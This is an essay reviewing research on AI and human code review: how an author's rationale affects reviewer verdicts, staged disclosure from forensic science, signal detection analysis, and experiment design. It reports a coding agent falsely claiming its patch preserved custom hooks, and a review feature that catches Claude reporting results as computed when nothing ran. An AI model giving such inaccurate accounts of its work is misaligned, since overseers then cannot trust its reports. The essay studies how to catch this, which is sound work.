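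Constraints like this one are intent information, since they bind any designer. Rejected alternatives are harder to classify. The reviewer can check the fact that "a background job would save a file", but is supposed to judge the conclusion "so we ruled it out". An example in Al Safwan and Servant's list of components shows why this difference matters. A developer must sort products by price on devices with little memory, and chooses heap sort because it needs hardly any extra space. The memory limit is a constraint, and a reviewer that didn't know it might propose a faster method that wouldn't fit. The developer also rejects bucket sort because the highest price isn't known before sorting. That reason is weak, because one pass through the list would find the highest price, although bucket sort would still need extra memory. A reviewer that treated the rejection as settled would miss the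 flaw in the developer's reasoning.

A list of rejected options can also keep the reviewer from thinking of others. In the export example, the reviewer might miss that the team could send the file in pieces, so that the program never waits more than 30 seconds for the next one. Advocates of supplying intent can avoid this by passing on only the constraints and letting the reviewer come up with alternatives. Al Safwan and Servant note that many schemes for recording design decisions build on models of argumentation. Such schemes store the requirements alongside the case for the chosen design, so the advocates will often have to extract the constraints themselves. Al Safwan and Servant's own findings are about commits, in which developers seldom record constraints or alternatives. If design documents have the same gaps, whoever requests a review will have to ask the designers for the constraints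 first.

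## The case for showing the author's reasons last, as claims to check

With staged disclosure, the reviewer judges the work from the request, the code and the repository before seeing the author's reasons. The reviewer then tests each reason as a claim.

The idea comes from forensic science. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner documents the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and states how confident they are in that analysis before seeing the suspect's print. An earlier method for DNA evidence, *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), let examiners revise their first analysis freely if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues limited those revisions.

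In code review, the diff corresponds to the trace and the author's account to the suspect's print. The reviewer still has to see the request first, because they can't judge a change such as the 300-second timeout without knowing its purpose. The reviewer eventually sees all the relevant information. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes the method as more about ordering information than preventing access to it.

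### The procedure

Applied to the retry loop from the online shop, the review has seven steps.

1. Read the original request. The owner wants up to three attempts, and customers must never pay twice.
2. State what a correct solution must do. A customer who wants one item must pay for it once, even if the gateway's answer gets lost and the customer orders again.
3. Inspect the diff and the code around it.
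4. Record a verdict and a confidence, for example "incorrect, 0.7", with the objections behind it. Here there are two: a retry may repeat the charge, and so may a new order after "payment failed".
5. Open the rationale.
6. Turn each claim into a check whose result could prove the claim wrong.
7. Change the verdict only on the result of a check.

Suppose the shop's code does send a key with each order, but the reviewer missed it in step 3 because another file creates it. The last two steps might then go as follows.

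| Author's claim | Check | Result | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Retries timed-out charges" | Make the stand-in gateway time out twice, then answer | Three calls, then success | None |
| "The gateway ignores duplicates" | Find the key and read the gateway's documentation | All three attempts send the same key, and the gateway drops repeats | Withdraw the first objection |
| "All tests pass" | Run the tests and read the stand-in gateway's code | They pass, but the stand-in can't charge anyone | None |
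| "Nobody can pay twice" | Let the stand-in record a charge, time out three times, then order again | Two charges | Keep the second objection |

The verdict is still "incorrect", but for one reason instead of two. A reviewer that believed the author would have accepted the loop, while one that never saw the author's explanation might have sent it back with a complaint about a part that works.

The third row shows why checking that the cited evidence exists is not enough. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of verification in pull requests by coding agents, advises reviewers to open the cited material and see whether it addresses the behaviour that changed.

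Order can matter within the rationale too. Dror and Kukucka (2021) note in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* that people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. According to the summary in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, their method starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A reviewer following that advice would read the test log before the pull request description, and the agent's reasoning trace last.

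Step 4 leaves a record, so anyone can later compare the reviewer's verdicts before and after reading the rationale. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous fingerprint identification had substantively revised the analysis after seeing the reference print. Nobody could have noticed the revisions without a written first analysis.

Dror and colleagues suggest capping the number of changes, letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it, or requiring extra scrutiny before an examiner alters a confident judgement. An additions-only rule would work badly in code review, because the reviewer could never withdraw its mistaken objection about the key. Step 7 instead ties each change to a result, because code reviewers can often settle a disagreement by running the program.

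### The hook that returned 999

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, studied whether reviewer models do better when they also receive the trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Their opening example is about cattrs, a Python library that turns data such as dictionaries into typed objects. Given the dictionary `{"x": "1"}` and a class `Inner` with one integer field, cattrs converts the text "1" into a number and returns `Inner(1)`. To change this behaviour, developers can register a hook, their own function, which cattrs should call whenever it builds an object of that class.

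The task was to add partial structuring to cattrs, so that when it can't convert some fields, it keeps the valid ones and reports errors for the rest. The coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, chose to write a separate conversion path instead of changing the existing one. In a message at step 8, it explained that the new path could still pass individual fields to the registered hooks, which "preserves custom hook behavior".

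The reviewer model treated that reassurance as a question. It registered a hook for `Inner` that ignores its input and always returns `Inner(999)`. The number works as a marker, since no ordinary conversion of "1" produces 999. In simplified form, the check was:

```python
conv = Converter()
conv.register_structure_hook(Inner, lambda data, _: Inner(999))

conv.structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)                # old path: Inner(999)
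conv.partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner).value  # new path: Inner(1)
```

The new path converted the text directly instead of calling the hook as the old path did, so a developer's customisation would silently stop working. The fault is easy to miss because `Inner(1)` is the right answer whenever nobody has registered a hook. The agent's statement was false, but because the reviewer didn't believe it, the reviewer could use it to work out where to look.

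Choosing the right check also mattered. The agent's message mentioned hooks for individual fields, and a reviewer that registered a hook only for the integer field might have seen it work and accepted the broader claim.

Luo and colleagues don't say which of their review procedures produced this check. A reviewer that saw the message first and doubted it could have run the same code, so the example supports testing the author's claims but isn't evidence for reading them last.

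### Published procedures and prompts

The closest match to staged disclosure in that study is a procedure called code-first adversarial scrutiny. The reviewer inspects the patch and the repository independently of the trajectory, then reads the trajectory to challenge its own first assessment. It turns the agent's assumptions, safety claims and test results into questions to test. The reviewer must report concrete problems in the code, so a complaint that the agent departed from its plan doesn't count as a finding. The procedure seems to reveal the user's request too late, though. The reviewer gets no separate task description, so it apparently first sees the request in the trajectory, after it has judged the code.

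Luo and colleagues also tried the opposite order with their evidence-linked map, in which a model reads the whole trajectory before any code and writes a list of questions. For each question, the model cites the event that prompted it and gives a place in the code, a plausible counterexample and a focused check. The map separates the agent's observations from its interpretations. The reviewer then runs at most ten focused probes, and a separate pass that starts from the code supplements the list. This is the most detailed published version of step 6. On average, it recovered somewhat more known problems than the code-first procedure, so careful checking may matter more than reading the reasons last.

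A version of step 2 appears in Qiu and Gill (2026), *Adversarial Review*, a paper that shares its title with the skills.sh prompt. One of the systems they compare, MARS, uses three independent reviewers and a fourth model to combine their reports. Its prompt tells each reviewer to work out what a correct fix would do "BEFORE reading the diff". But the diff comes before that instruction in the same message, so the model already has it in context. To enforce the order, the system would have to send the request first and hold back the diff until the model had answered.

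Qiu and Gill's own system has a rule much like step 7. A reviewer examines a change, and a second model, the critic, challenges the review until the two agree. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic withdrew the point, so the final review left the bug out. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic must label each challenge to a finding as either backed by contradicting code or only a doubt. If it is only a doubt, the reviewer must cite code to keep or drop the finding.

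They tested both versions on 100 real pull requests and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's comments that match human reviewers' comments with the share of the human comments that it finds. The new prompts raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with about 0.50 for the systems without a critic. The citation rule may not explain the whole gain, because the new prompts also told the reviewer to keep every finding that the critic accepted. In addition, the persuasive arguments in this test came from another reviewing model, not from the code's author.

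A review skill (a reusable set of instructions for an agent) from Nous Research divides the review into rounds. In the first, the reviewer reads the diff before the implementer's summary, forms a judgement, and then investigates every mismatch with the summary. In the second, it runs the work and tests each claim. From the third onwards, it audits the work against the original task. The review moves to the next round only if the reviewer requests changes, so the reviewer would apparently never run a flawed change that passed the first round.

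Claim checking is also a product feature. Anthropic's *The reviewer* describes a built-in step that compares Claude's recent responses with the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran. For example, it looks for results that Claude reported as computed when nothing ran. This suits claims that work was completed, which can usually be checked against the record. A claim about how an outside gateway behaves would need a further check.

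### The costs

Luo and colleagues measured the resources each procedure uses with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer. The table gives the range of median values per review across six combinations of coding model and review tool. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Procedure | Input tokens (thousands) | Minutes | Estimated cost (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff and repository only | 176–408 | 1.85–2.42 | 0.36–0.56 |
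| With the user's and agent's messages | 205–442 | 1.88–2.90 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Code-first adversarial scrutiny | 488–799 | 2.57–4.05 | 0.71–1.06 |
| Evidence-linked map | 965–1,545 | 3.22–7.12 | 1.13–2.06 |

Code-first scrutiny cost about 30 to 65 cents more per review than reading the diff and repository alone. Most of the increase seems to come from the extra work, since adding only the author's messages cost at most 14 cents more. Qiu and Gill's system used about 4.5 times as many tokens as an agent working without a reviewer, though that figure includes reviewing the plan and revising the code.

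A long rationale may also make the reviewer less likely to follow the rules for handling it. Qiu and Gill warn that models still forget or ignore instructions, especially as their context fills up. Staged disclosure presents the author's account shortly before the final decision, when the reviewer most needs to remember that only the result of a check may change the verdict. Reviewers also may not read the whole trajectory when they have access to it. Those in Luo and colleagues' study retrieved only about 10% of the text.

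A reviewer that has written "incorrect, 0.7" may design its later checks to confirm that verdict. Dror acknowledges that a first hypothesis exposes people to confirmation bias, but he argues that investigators can hardly avoid forming one. He says they should therefore base it on the evidence before they hear anyone else's, and he recommends considering several. A reviewer model could consider more than one by writing down in step 4 what would make the patch correct and what would make it flawed. To test whether an independent first answer protects a model at all, researchers have had models solve a problem before judging someone else's solution.

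The second stage could also go to a new session, which would read the first verdict as a document instead of as its own earlier words. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) does something similar with review comments. A separate model, given only the diff and none of the first reviewer's exploration, tries to refute each comment. This is meant to avoid the self-reinforcing bias of a model that criticises its own work. In the retry example, though, a model given only the diff couldn't find the key.

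The second stage is also better at correcting wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances. The author's pointer to the key can correct a reviewer who wrongly rejected the loop. But if the reviewer accepted a flawed change and the author never mentions the flaw, every claim may pass its check, leaving the reviewer with no reason to look again.

Some claims can't be checked, for instance when the gateway's documentation is private and nobody is allowed to experiment on live payments, so the first verdict stands. If that verdict was a rejection, sound work has to wait until someone supplies evidence.

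## How to measure whether a rationale changes a reviewer's verdict

An experiment on rationales has to hold the work fixed, because careful authors may both explain their code and get it right. The experimenter gives a reviewer model the same patch in two separate sessions, once alone and once with the author's rationale, and changes nothing else in the prompt. Since the patch is the same both times, a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the added text.

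*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called JUPE, built on this plan. A model answers questions about images such as charts and medical scans, and other models judge each answer with or without an explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses restaurant recommendations. In each of its 19 tasks, a user lists requirements, such as a low price and good service, and an assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets them all or one that fails exactly one. The reviewer also gets excerpts from customer reviews, including one that reveals the failure. The assistant's account of its work varies from none to eight steps that include a claim to have rechecked the failed requirement.

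### Sound work belongs in the test too

A test made up only of flawed work would favour a reviewer that rejects everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, but one contains a bug, and the reviewer sees only one at a time. GPT-4.1 missed just 1.8% of the buggy modules but also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Pairing makes the comparison fairer, because a confusing specification makes both modules harder to judge.

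Experimenters should also check whether a reviewer that rejects a flawed patch has found the flaw. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. If a rationale persuaded such a reviewer to accept a buggy module, the rejection it overturned would often have been a lucky guess. The same check matters when rejections go up. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" when the surrounding text changed, without identifying the actual vulnerability.

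### What to compare the rationale with

Adding a rationale makes the prompt longer, introduces confident technical prose, and gives reasons for accepting this particular patch. Control conditions separate the effects of these three changes. The examples below are for the retry loop in the online shop's checkout.

| Text shown with the patch | Example | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The diff alone | The reviewer's own judgement |
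| Empty explanation | "I looked at the loop, its structure and the code around it before finishing." | The effect of having any explanation there |
| Explanation of another patch | "The index now updates nightly, so searches no longer time out." | The effect of technical prose that doesn't support this patch |
| Honest rationale | "client.py sends a key and the gateway drops repeats. I haven't tested a new order after a failure." | The value of true information, including admitted doubts |
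| Mistaken but sincere rationale | "The gateway ignores duplicates, so retrying is safe." | The effect of the reasons that come with real errors |

An empty explanation should not endorse the patch, or it becomes a weak rationale. Cai and colleagues checked their empty explanations with a language model that estimates how strongly one text supports another. Ordinary explanations averaged 0.695 for support of the answer, and empty ones averaged 0.002. An explanation of a different patch isn't quite neutral. A reviewer could take it as a sign that the author was confused, and in JUPE it made every judge more inclined to reject.

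The mistaken but sincere rationale matters most for everyday review, but it is the hardest to obtain because the experimenter needs a model's real mistake and the reasoning it produced while making it. JUPE's main set contains 96 such wrong answers and 84 right ones. For another 70 questions that were so easy models rarely got them wrong, Cai and colleagues told a model to invent a wrong answer and a convincing case for it. These invented cases show how a deliberately misleading author could affect a reviewer, which may differ from the effect of an honest mistake.

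Wording needs a control as well. Shahriar and colleagues tested each cue in two phrasings, so that one odd sentence couldn't produce the whole effect. They also included a neutral prompt. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a difference in verdicts came from the reassuring cue or the alarming one.

### Readier to accept, or worse at telling the difference

A rationale could make a reviewer pass more flawed patches by making it less inclined to reject patches in general (a change in its criterion) or less able to tell flawed patches from sound ones (a change in its discriminability). Signal detection theory has formulas for both measures, which use the share of flawed patches that the reviewer rejects (the correct rejection rate) and the share of sound patches that it rejects (the false rejection rate).

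d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

The formulas assume that each patch looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. The suspicion levels of sound patches form one bell curve, and those of flawed patches form another, further to the right. The reviewer rejects any patch above some threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. If c is zero, the reviewer leans neither way, and if c is negative, it leans toward accepting.

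Suppose a reviewer judges 100 flawed and 100 sound patches, first without rationales and then with them. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Flawed patches rejected | Sound patches rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationale | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| With rationale, outcome A | 65 | 10 | 1.67 | −0.45 | 77.5% |
| With rationale, outcome B | 65 | 20 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 72.5% |

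In outcome A, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.67, almost what it was before. The reviewer still tells sound patches from flawed ones about as well, but is more willing to accept both. Accuracy falls by only 2.5 points because ten more correct acceptances offset most of the fifteen extra false ones. In outcome B, the reviewer accepts the same 35 flawed patches but no more sound ones, so its ability to tell them apart has declined. An experiment with only flawed patches would have produced the same result for A and B. Cai and colleagues report that JUPE's judges shifted, on average, as in outcome A.

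The two outcomes call for different remedies. A team that sees outcome A could tell the reviewer to be stricter or change the score at which the review tool blocks a patch. In outcome B, a stricter reviewer would catch more flaws only by rejecting more sound work than it did before. Similarly, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models can have very different thresholds, and so may need different corrections, even if they have the same AUROC, a common measure of how well a model's scores separate two groups.

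### How far to trust d′

With 100 patches of each kind, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.2, so a reviewer whose true d′ is 1.68 could easily score anywhere between 1.3 and 2.1. The lack of a significant change in d′ in an experiment of this size therefore doesn't show that discriminability stayed the same. To show that, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest change they would consider negligible, then rule out anything larger.

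The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Suppose the curve for flawed patches is one and a half times as wide as the other, and the reviewer again starts by rejecting 80% of flawed and 20% of sound patches. If it raises its threshold until it rejects only 10% of sound patches, it rejects 71% of flawed ones. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.83 instead of 1.68, so the reviewer appears to have improved even though only the threshold has changed. Researchers can check for this by asking for confidence ratings as well as verdicts. The ratings let them fit a model in which the widths differ, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* recommends.

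Rates of 0% and 100% also make z infinite. The usual fix adds half a rejection to the count and one patch to the total. A reviewer that rejects all 57 flawed patches then gets a rate of 57.5/58 and a z of 2.38. If it rejected all 570 in a larger test, its z would be 3.13, so d′ partly depends on the number of patches tested.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which reviewers rejected nearly every flawed recommendation because the revealing excerpt was always in view. When the excerpts didn't say which restaurant they described, detailed accounts raised the share of sound recommendations that the reviewers as a group rejected from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the criterion changed, since d′ was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with a detailed one. (They define c with the opposite sign, so their negative values mean readiness to reject.) But d′ would have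 fallen if detection hadn't risen from 98.6% to 100%, a small change that has a large effect on d′ so close to the maximum. The reported figures for the most affected reviewer, qwen3-next-80b, imply that it rejected every flawed item both with and without an account, which left no room for detection to rise, and that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. The experiment clearly shows that detailed accounts can cause false rejections, but it is weaker evidence that they don't reduce a reviewer's discriminability.

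### What a shift is worth

Real patches are rarely half flawed. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 are, and that the reviewer's rates are those in the table.

| | Flawed patches merged | Sound patches sent back | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationale | 20 | 180 | 80% |
| Outcome A | 35 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Outcome B | 35 | 180 | 78.5% |

In outcome A the team merges 15 more flawed patches and sends back 90 fewer sound ones. That is a good trade if merging a flawed patch does less than six times as much harm as sending back a sound one (90 / 15 = 6). This might be true of a spelling error on a help page, but is unlikely to be true of a loop that charges customers twice. Accuracy now rises by 7.5 points, although the reviewer's behaviour is the same as in the earlier table, where accuracy fell. Outcome B is a loss however much harm each kind of error does.

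The break-even point depends on how common flaws are. If half of all patches were flawed, outcome A would be worth having only if merging a flawed patch did less than two thirds as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If 2% were flawed, merging a flawed patch could do up to 33 times as much harm. Even when outcome A is worth having, that is a poor reason to show rationales, because a more lenient instruction might produce the same shift without them.

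The same calculation works for a shift towards rejection. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed items, a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. At their rates, the threshold would be 135 times if only one item in ten were flawed.

### Information and length

Some of a rationale's influence is legitimate, so an experiment shouldn't count every change of verdict as bias. An experimenter can estimate how much information the text carries by showing a model the rationales without the patches and asking which ones belong to flawed work. If the model can't beat chance, the wording alone doesn't justify a change of verdict, though a claim the reviewer can check against the code still might. Cai and colleagues ran a related test by replacing the images with blanks for 11 of their judges.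 Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by generating the accounts from templates, so accounts of right and wrong recommendations read alike.

A rationale can also influence a reviewer through its content or through its presentation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) separates the two using 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill argued each side, sometimes from only the facts and the central legal question, and sometimes after also reading a summary of the real parties' arguments. Giving every model that summary should narrow the gap between strong and weak advocates if the strong ones win by thinking of better points, but should make little difference if they win through presentation. A code experiment could do the same by giving a strong and a weak writer an identical list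 of facts about a patch. Unlike the code experiment, the legal one can't show whether persuasion made the verdicts worse, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

Length is simpler to control. JUPE's explanations of the real answers all have a target of 80 to 100 words. In the restaurant study, the more detailed accounts are also longer, but Chen and colleagues give two reasons to think length isn't the whole explanation. For qwen3-next-80b, the longest account produced slightly fewer false rejections than the second longest (96% against 98%). And labelling each excerpt with its restaurant cut false rejections by 20 to 32 points while the accounts stayed the same length. The labelling result shows that something besides length matters. Padding the shorter accounts with empty text would test directly whether length also has an effect.

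### Planted errors and faulty answer keys

Experimenters often plant bugs because they then know exactly where each one is, but planted bugs are easier to find. Mahmud had 12 reviewers check the same 42 chip designs with real and with planted bugs, giving 504 reviews of each kind. The reviewers missed 28 real bugs, which other models had made while writing the code, but only 9 planted ones. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both sets. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap for code review, with F1 92% lower on real samples alone. Its planted bugs were small, with a median of five lines, and followed well-known patterns. Planted bugs may also stand out because inserted code can differ in style from the code around it, a risk that *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges in its own data.

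Planting bugs to study rationales could make the rationales look less harmful than they are. If the experimenter breaks a sound patch but keeps the author's explanation, the explanation no longer matches the code, and a careful reviewer may notice. When an agent makes a real error, its explanation usually fits the error, because both come from the same misunderstanding.

Work assumed to be sound may already contain defects. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and texts and scored every other finding as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified a defect that was already there. *Beyond Single Bugs* has the same limitation. If a rationale led a reviewer to a real bug that nobody had planted, this scoring would count the finding as a false alarm.

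Tests hidden from the reviewer often decide which patches count as flawed, and these tests can be wrong too. Mahmud examined 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module worked the same way as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the missed bugs. The reviewers had also seemed to have a blind spot for code from one generator, but this disappeared once the six pairs were removed. Such errors are especially damaging in a study of rationales, because if a test wrongly fails a working patch, the author correctly explains why the patch works, and the reviewer agrees, the experiment records a case of misleading persuasion.

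### Repeated runs

Running the condition without rationales twice shows how many verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. In three runs of the same review, reviewers found 56, 37 and 29 of Song's 150 planted errors, so a single run with rationales and a single run without them could differ by a lot through chance alone. The amount of variation also depends on the model. In the restaurant study, minimax-m2.5 changed its decision between runs in 16.8% of cases, but two Claude models did so in only about 1%.

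Running a reviewer more times on the same patches doesn't replace testing more patches. When Mahmud sampled five verdicts per module from three models, 93–94% of modules got the same verdict all five times, and taking the majority didn't improve accuracy because the errors were systematic. If repeated verdicts on the same patch have a correlation of 0.9, three runs on each of 100 patches give about as much information as single runs on 107 patches, not 300. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their 4,551 judgments as repeated measurements of 19 tasks. Leaving out any one task changes their main estimates little, but 19 tasks from one domain are still a narrow sample.

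Because each patch appears in both conditions, verdicts are best compared patch by patch. The drop from 80 to 65 rejections in the worked example could mean that 15 flawed patches went from rejection to acceptance and none went the other way, or that 25 went from rejection to acceptance and 10 went the other way. McNemar's test, which counts only the verdicts that changed, gives a p-value of about 0.00006 in the first case and 0.017 in the second. Both are statistically significant, but the reviewer in the second case is much less predictable.

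### Saved work and fresh work

Experimenters usually hold the work fixed by saving it and showing it to every reviewer. Coding agents, however, often review what they have just written in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more lenient towards their own fresh output than towards saved work by someone else, even when the prompt presented the saved work as the model's own. A reviewer that does well on saved examples may therefore do worse in use. To cover this situation while keeping the work fixed, an experimenter can have a model write a patch and judge it in the same conversation, then show the identical patch to the same model in a new one.

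That comparison is hard to interpret because a new session removes more than authorship. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, the reviewer in the new session got only the finished work, without the conversation, the reasoning or the original instructions, so it lost both the author's arguments and the statement of intent. Song acknowledges this in the later paper, where the new session's advantage is no longer significant, and calls for an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer model and the context independently. Even that experiment couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the stated intent if it only included or omitted the context as a whole.

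### Crossing intent with argument

To separate the two, an experiment can vary them independently, so that every patch appears in four versions.

| | No argument | With argument |
|---|---|---|
| Request withheld | Diff | Diff, author's argument |
| Request supplied | Diff, owner's request | Diff, owner's request, author's argument |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the argument, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the request. The design can also show whether one changes the effect of the other. Suppose the argument lowers c by 0.45 when the reviewer hasn't seen the request but only by 0.15 when it has. Seeing the request would then prevent two-thirds of the shift, and a team could worry less about supplying both.

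Mahmud crossed two changes to a review prompt in this way, using three models. Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the reviewer to trace the code's logic lowered it by about 1 point if the verdict still came first. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by about 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects, which testing each one alone would have missed. The reviewer must therefore answer in the same format in all four versions.

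The patches should include two kinds of flaw. Some, like an unprotected retry, are visible to anyone who reads the code and the repository. Others, like the timeout of 300 seconds, are flaws only in relation to the request. Advocates of supplying intent expect the request to raise d′ mainly for the second kind. Advocates of withholding the argument expect it to lower c, and perhaps d′, for both kinds.

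The hardest part is writing arguments that don't reveal the request. "Exports take 240 seconds, so 300 is enough" is an argument, but it also reveals the purpose. The timeout example can be used to test for such leaks. The experimenter pairs the same diff with each owner's request, so that it is sound in one case and flawed in the other. A reviewer who sees only the diff can't tell the two cases apart and will reject both equally often, so d′ is 0. If d′ rises clearly above 0 when the reviewer also sees the argument but not the request, the argument has revealed something about the purpose.

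A fifth version can test staged disclosure, in which the reviewer reads the argument only after recording a verdict. To see whether the order matters, we can compare its final verdict with the one it gives when it sees everything at once. Its first verdict should match the one from the version with the request alone, which gives another check on run-to-run variation. With 200 patches and three runs of each version, the experiment needs 3,000 reviews per model. At the prices Luo and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, that would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,100. Collecting 100 real errors, each with the explanation its author wrote at the time, would probably take more effort than running the reviews.

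## Whether human reviewers are swayed by the author's account

The same kind of experiment would work with people. Conley's blog post on code review, *The Importance of First Impressions*, proposed having one group of developers review a change on its own and another review the same change with the author's comments, then counting the defects each group found. The studies described here come close to this test in different ways, but none varied only the author's rationale while people searched for defects.

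### Annotated changes at Cisco

The closest evidence to field data comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product called MeetingPlace for ten months. SmartBear, which made their review tool, collected data on 2,500 reviews and finished the study in May 2006. A summary of the study, CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, reports that in about 15% of the reviews, the author added comments for reviewers beforehand. Reviewers recorded hardly any defects in those changes.

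Jason Cohen, who founded SmartBear, gives more detail in his book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. In a passage Conley quotes, Cohen says the comments show which files to read first and defend "the reason and methods behind each code modification", so the comments included rationale. Reviews found 32 defects per 1,000 lines on average, but never more than 30 when the author had annotated the change. The most common result for an annotated change was no defects at all, which is less striking given that 61% of all the reviews in SmartBear's sample also found none. Ganssle, an engineer who reviewed the book, complained that it doesn't make clear what "annotates" means or how annotating differs from decent commenting.

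SmartBear offered two explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the comments, or the comments may have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. In the company's example, an author writes "Here's where I call foo()", and the reviewer confirms that the call is there without asking whether the program should make it.

Defect counts can't separate these explanations, because a review records only the defects that somebody finds.

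defects recorded = defects present × share that reviewers find

Suppose a typical change has 40 defects per 1,000 lines and reviewers find 80% of them, or 32. If reviewers find only 8 per 1,000 lines in annotated changes, authors may have already removed 30 of the 40, leaving reviewers to find 80% of the rest. Or authors may have removed none, and reviewers found only 20%. Counting the defects that surfaced after the review would show which was true.

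SmartBear instead read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews and decided that the first explanation was clearly right. Reviewers often argued with the author's comments, and some were plainly thinking about effects elsewhere in the code. These reviewers hadn't stopped thinking, but they may still have found fewer defects than they would have without the comments. It is also unclear how many annotated reviews SmartBear read. Conley's summary of the book describes the 300 as a random draw from all 2,500 reviews, in which case only about 45 of the 300 would have been annotated. Conley also wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that the author had annotated, which the book doesn't report.

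Cohen conceded to Conley by email that the conclusion doesn't come from a controlled experiment and suffers from selection bias. Authors chose whether to annotate, so the annotated changes may have come from more careful people or been simpler.

SmartBear also had a commercial reason to prefer the explanation in which the reviews worked, because it sells review software. Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study used "our tool", and SmartBear cites the study in its marketing. The finding doesn't directly favour the product, though, since authors can annotate their code in any tool.

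Even if SmartBear is right, its data don't show that reviewers should see the author's comments. SmartBear attributes the benefit to writing the comments, so a team could ask the author to write them and then withhold them until the reviewer has reached a first verdict.

### Ratings that follow a hint

Anchoring experiments give firmer evidence of influence, but on a different kind of judgement. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave students on a master's course in software engineering three short Java methods and warned them that the code might contain bugs. For each of five inputs, the students worked out what the method should return according to its documentation and what it actually returned. One group saw an invented score of 4 beside the code for how hard it was to understand, and the other group saw a score of 8. The students then gave their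 own ratings from 0 to 10.

The score had a large effect on the ratings, with the two groups' averages 1.29 standard deviations apart (d = −1.29). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average student in the group with the higher ratings found the code harder than about 90% of the other group did. The score didn't seem to affect how long the students took or how many answers they got right.

The task is fairly close to code review, since the students had to notice where the code departed from its description. The result suggests that a hint can change people's opinion of code without changing what they find in it. But there were only 43 students, and if the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would detect a difference of half a standard deviation in correctness only about one time in three. The score also didn't indicate whether the code was correct, so it gave the students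 no reason to overlook a bug.

In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) moved the hint to the instructions and recruited 206 students and 50 professionals. Before showing the code, they told some participants that an expert system had rated its difficulty 3 out of 10, told others the rating was 8, and gave the rest no rating. Each participant then rated either an easy or a hard piece of code from 1 to 10. The averages below combine the published figures for students and professionals.

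| Hint in the instructions | Average rating, easy code | Average rating, hard code |
|---|---|---|
| "3 out of 10" | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| None | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| "8 out of 10" | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The two hints were five points apart, and they moved the average rating by about 1.5 points for the hard code and 0.5 for the easy code, though the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant. The hint influenced people's ratings less than the real difficulty of the code did. Its standardised effect was 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.27, compared with 0.418 for difficulty. Oddly, people who got no hint rated the easy code as harder than either of the other groups did. A few extreme ratings may explain this, since the students' median was 2 in all three groups.

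The study found no difference between students and professionals. That comparison is weak because some combinations of hint and code had only two or five professionals, and six of the 50 were researchers.

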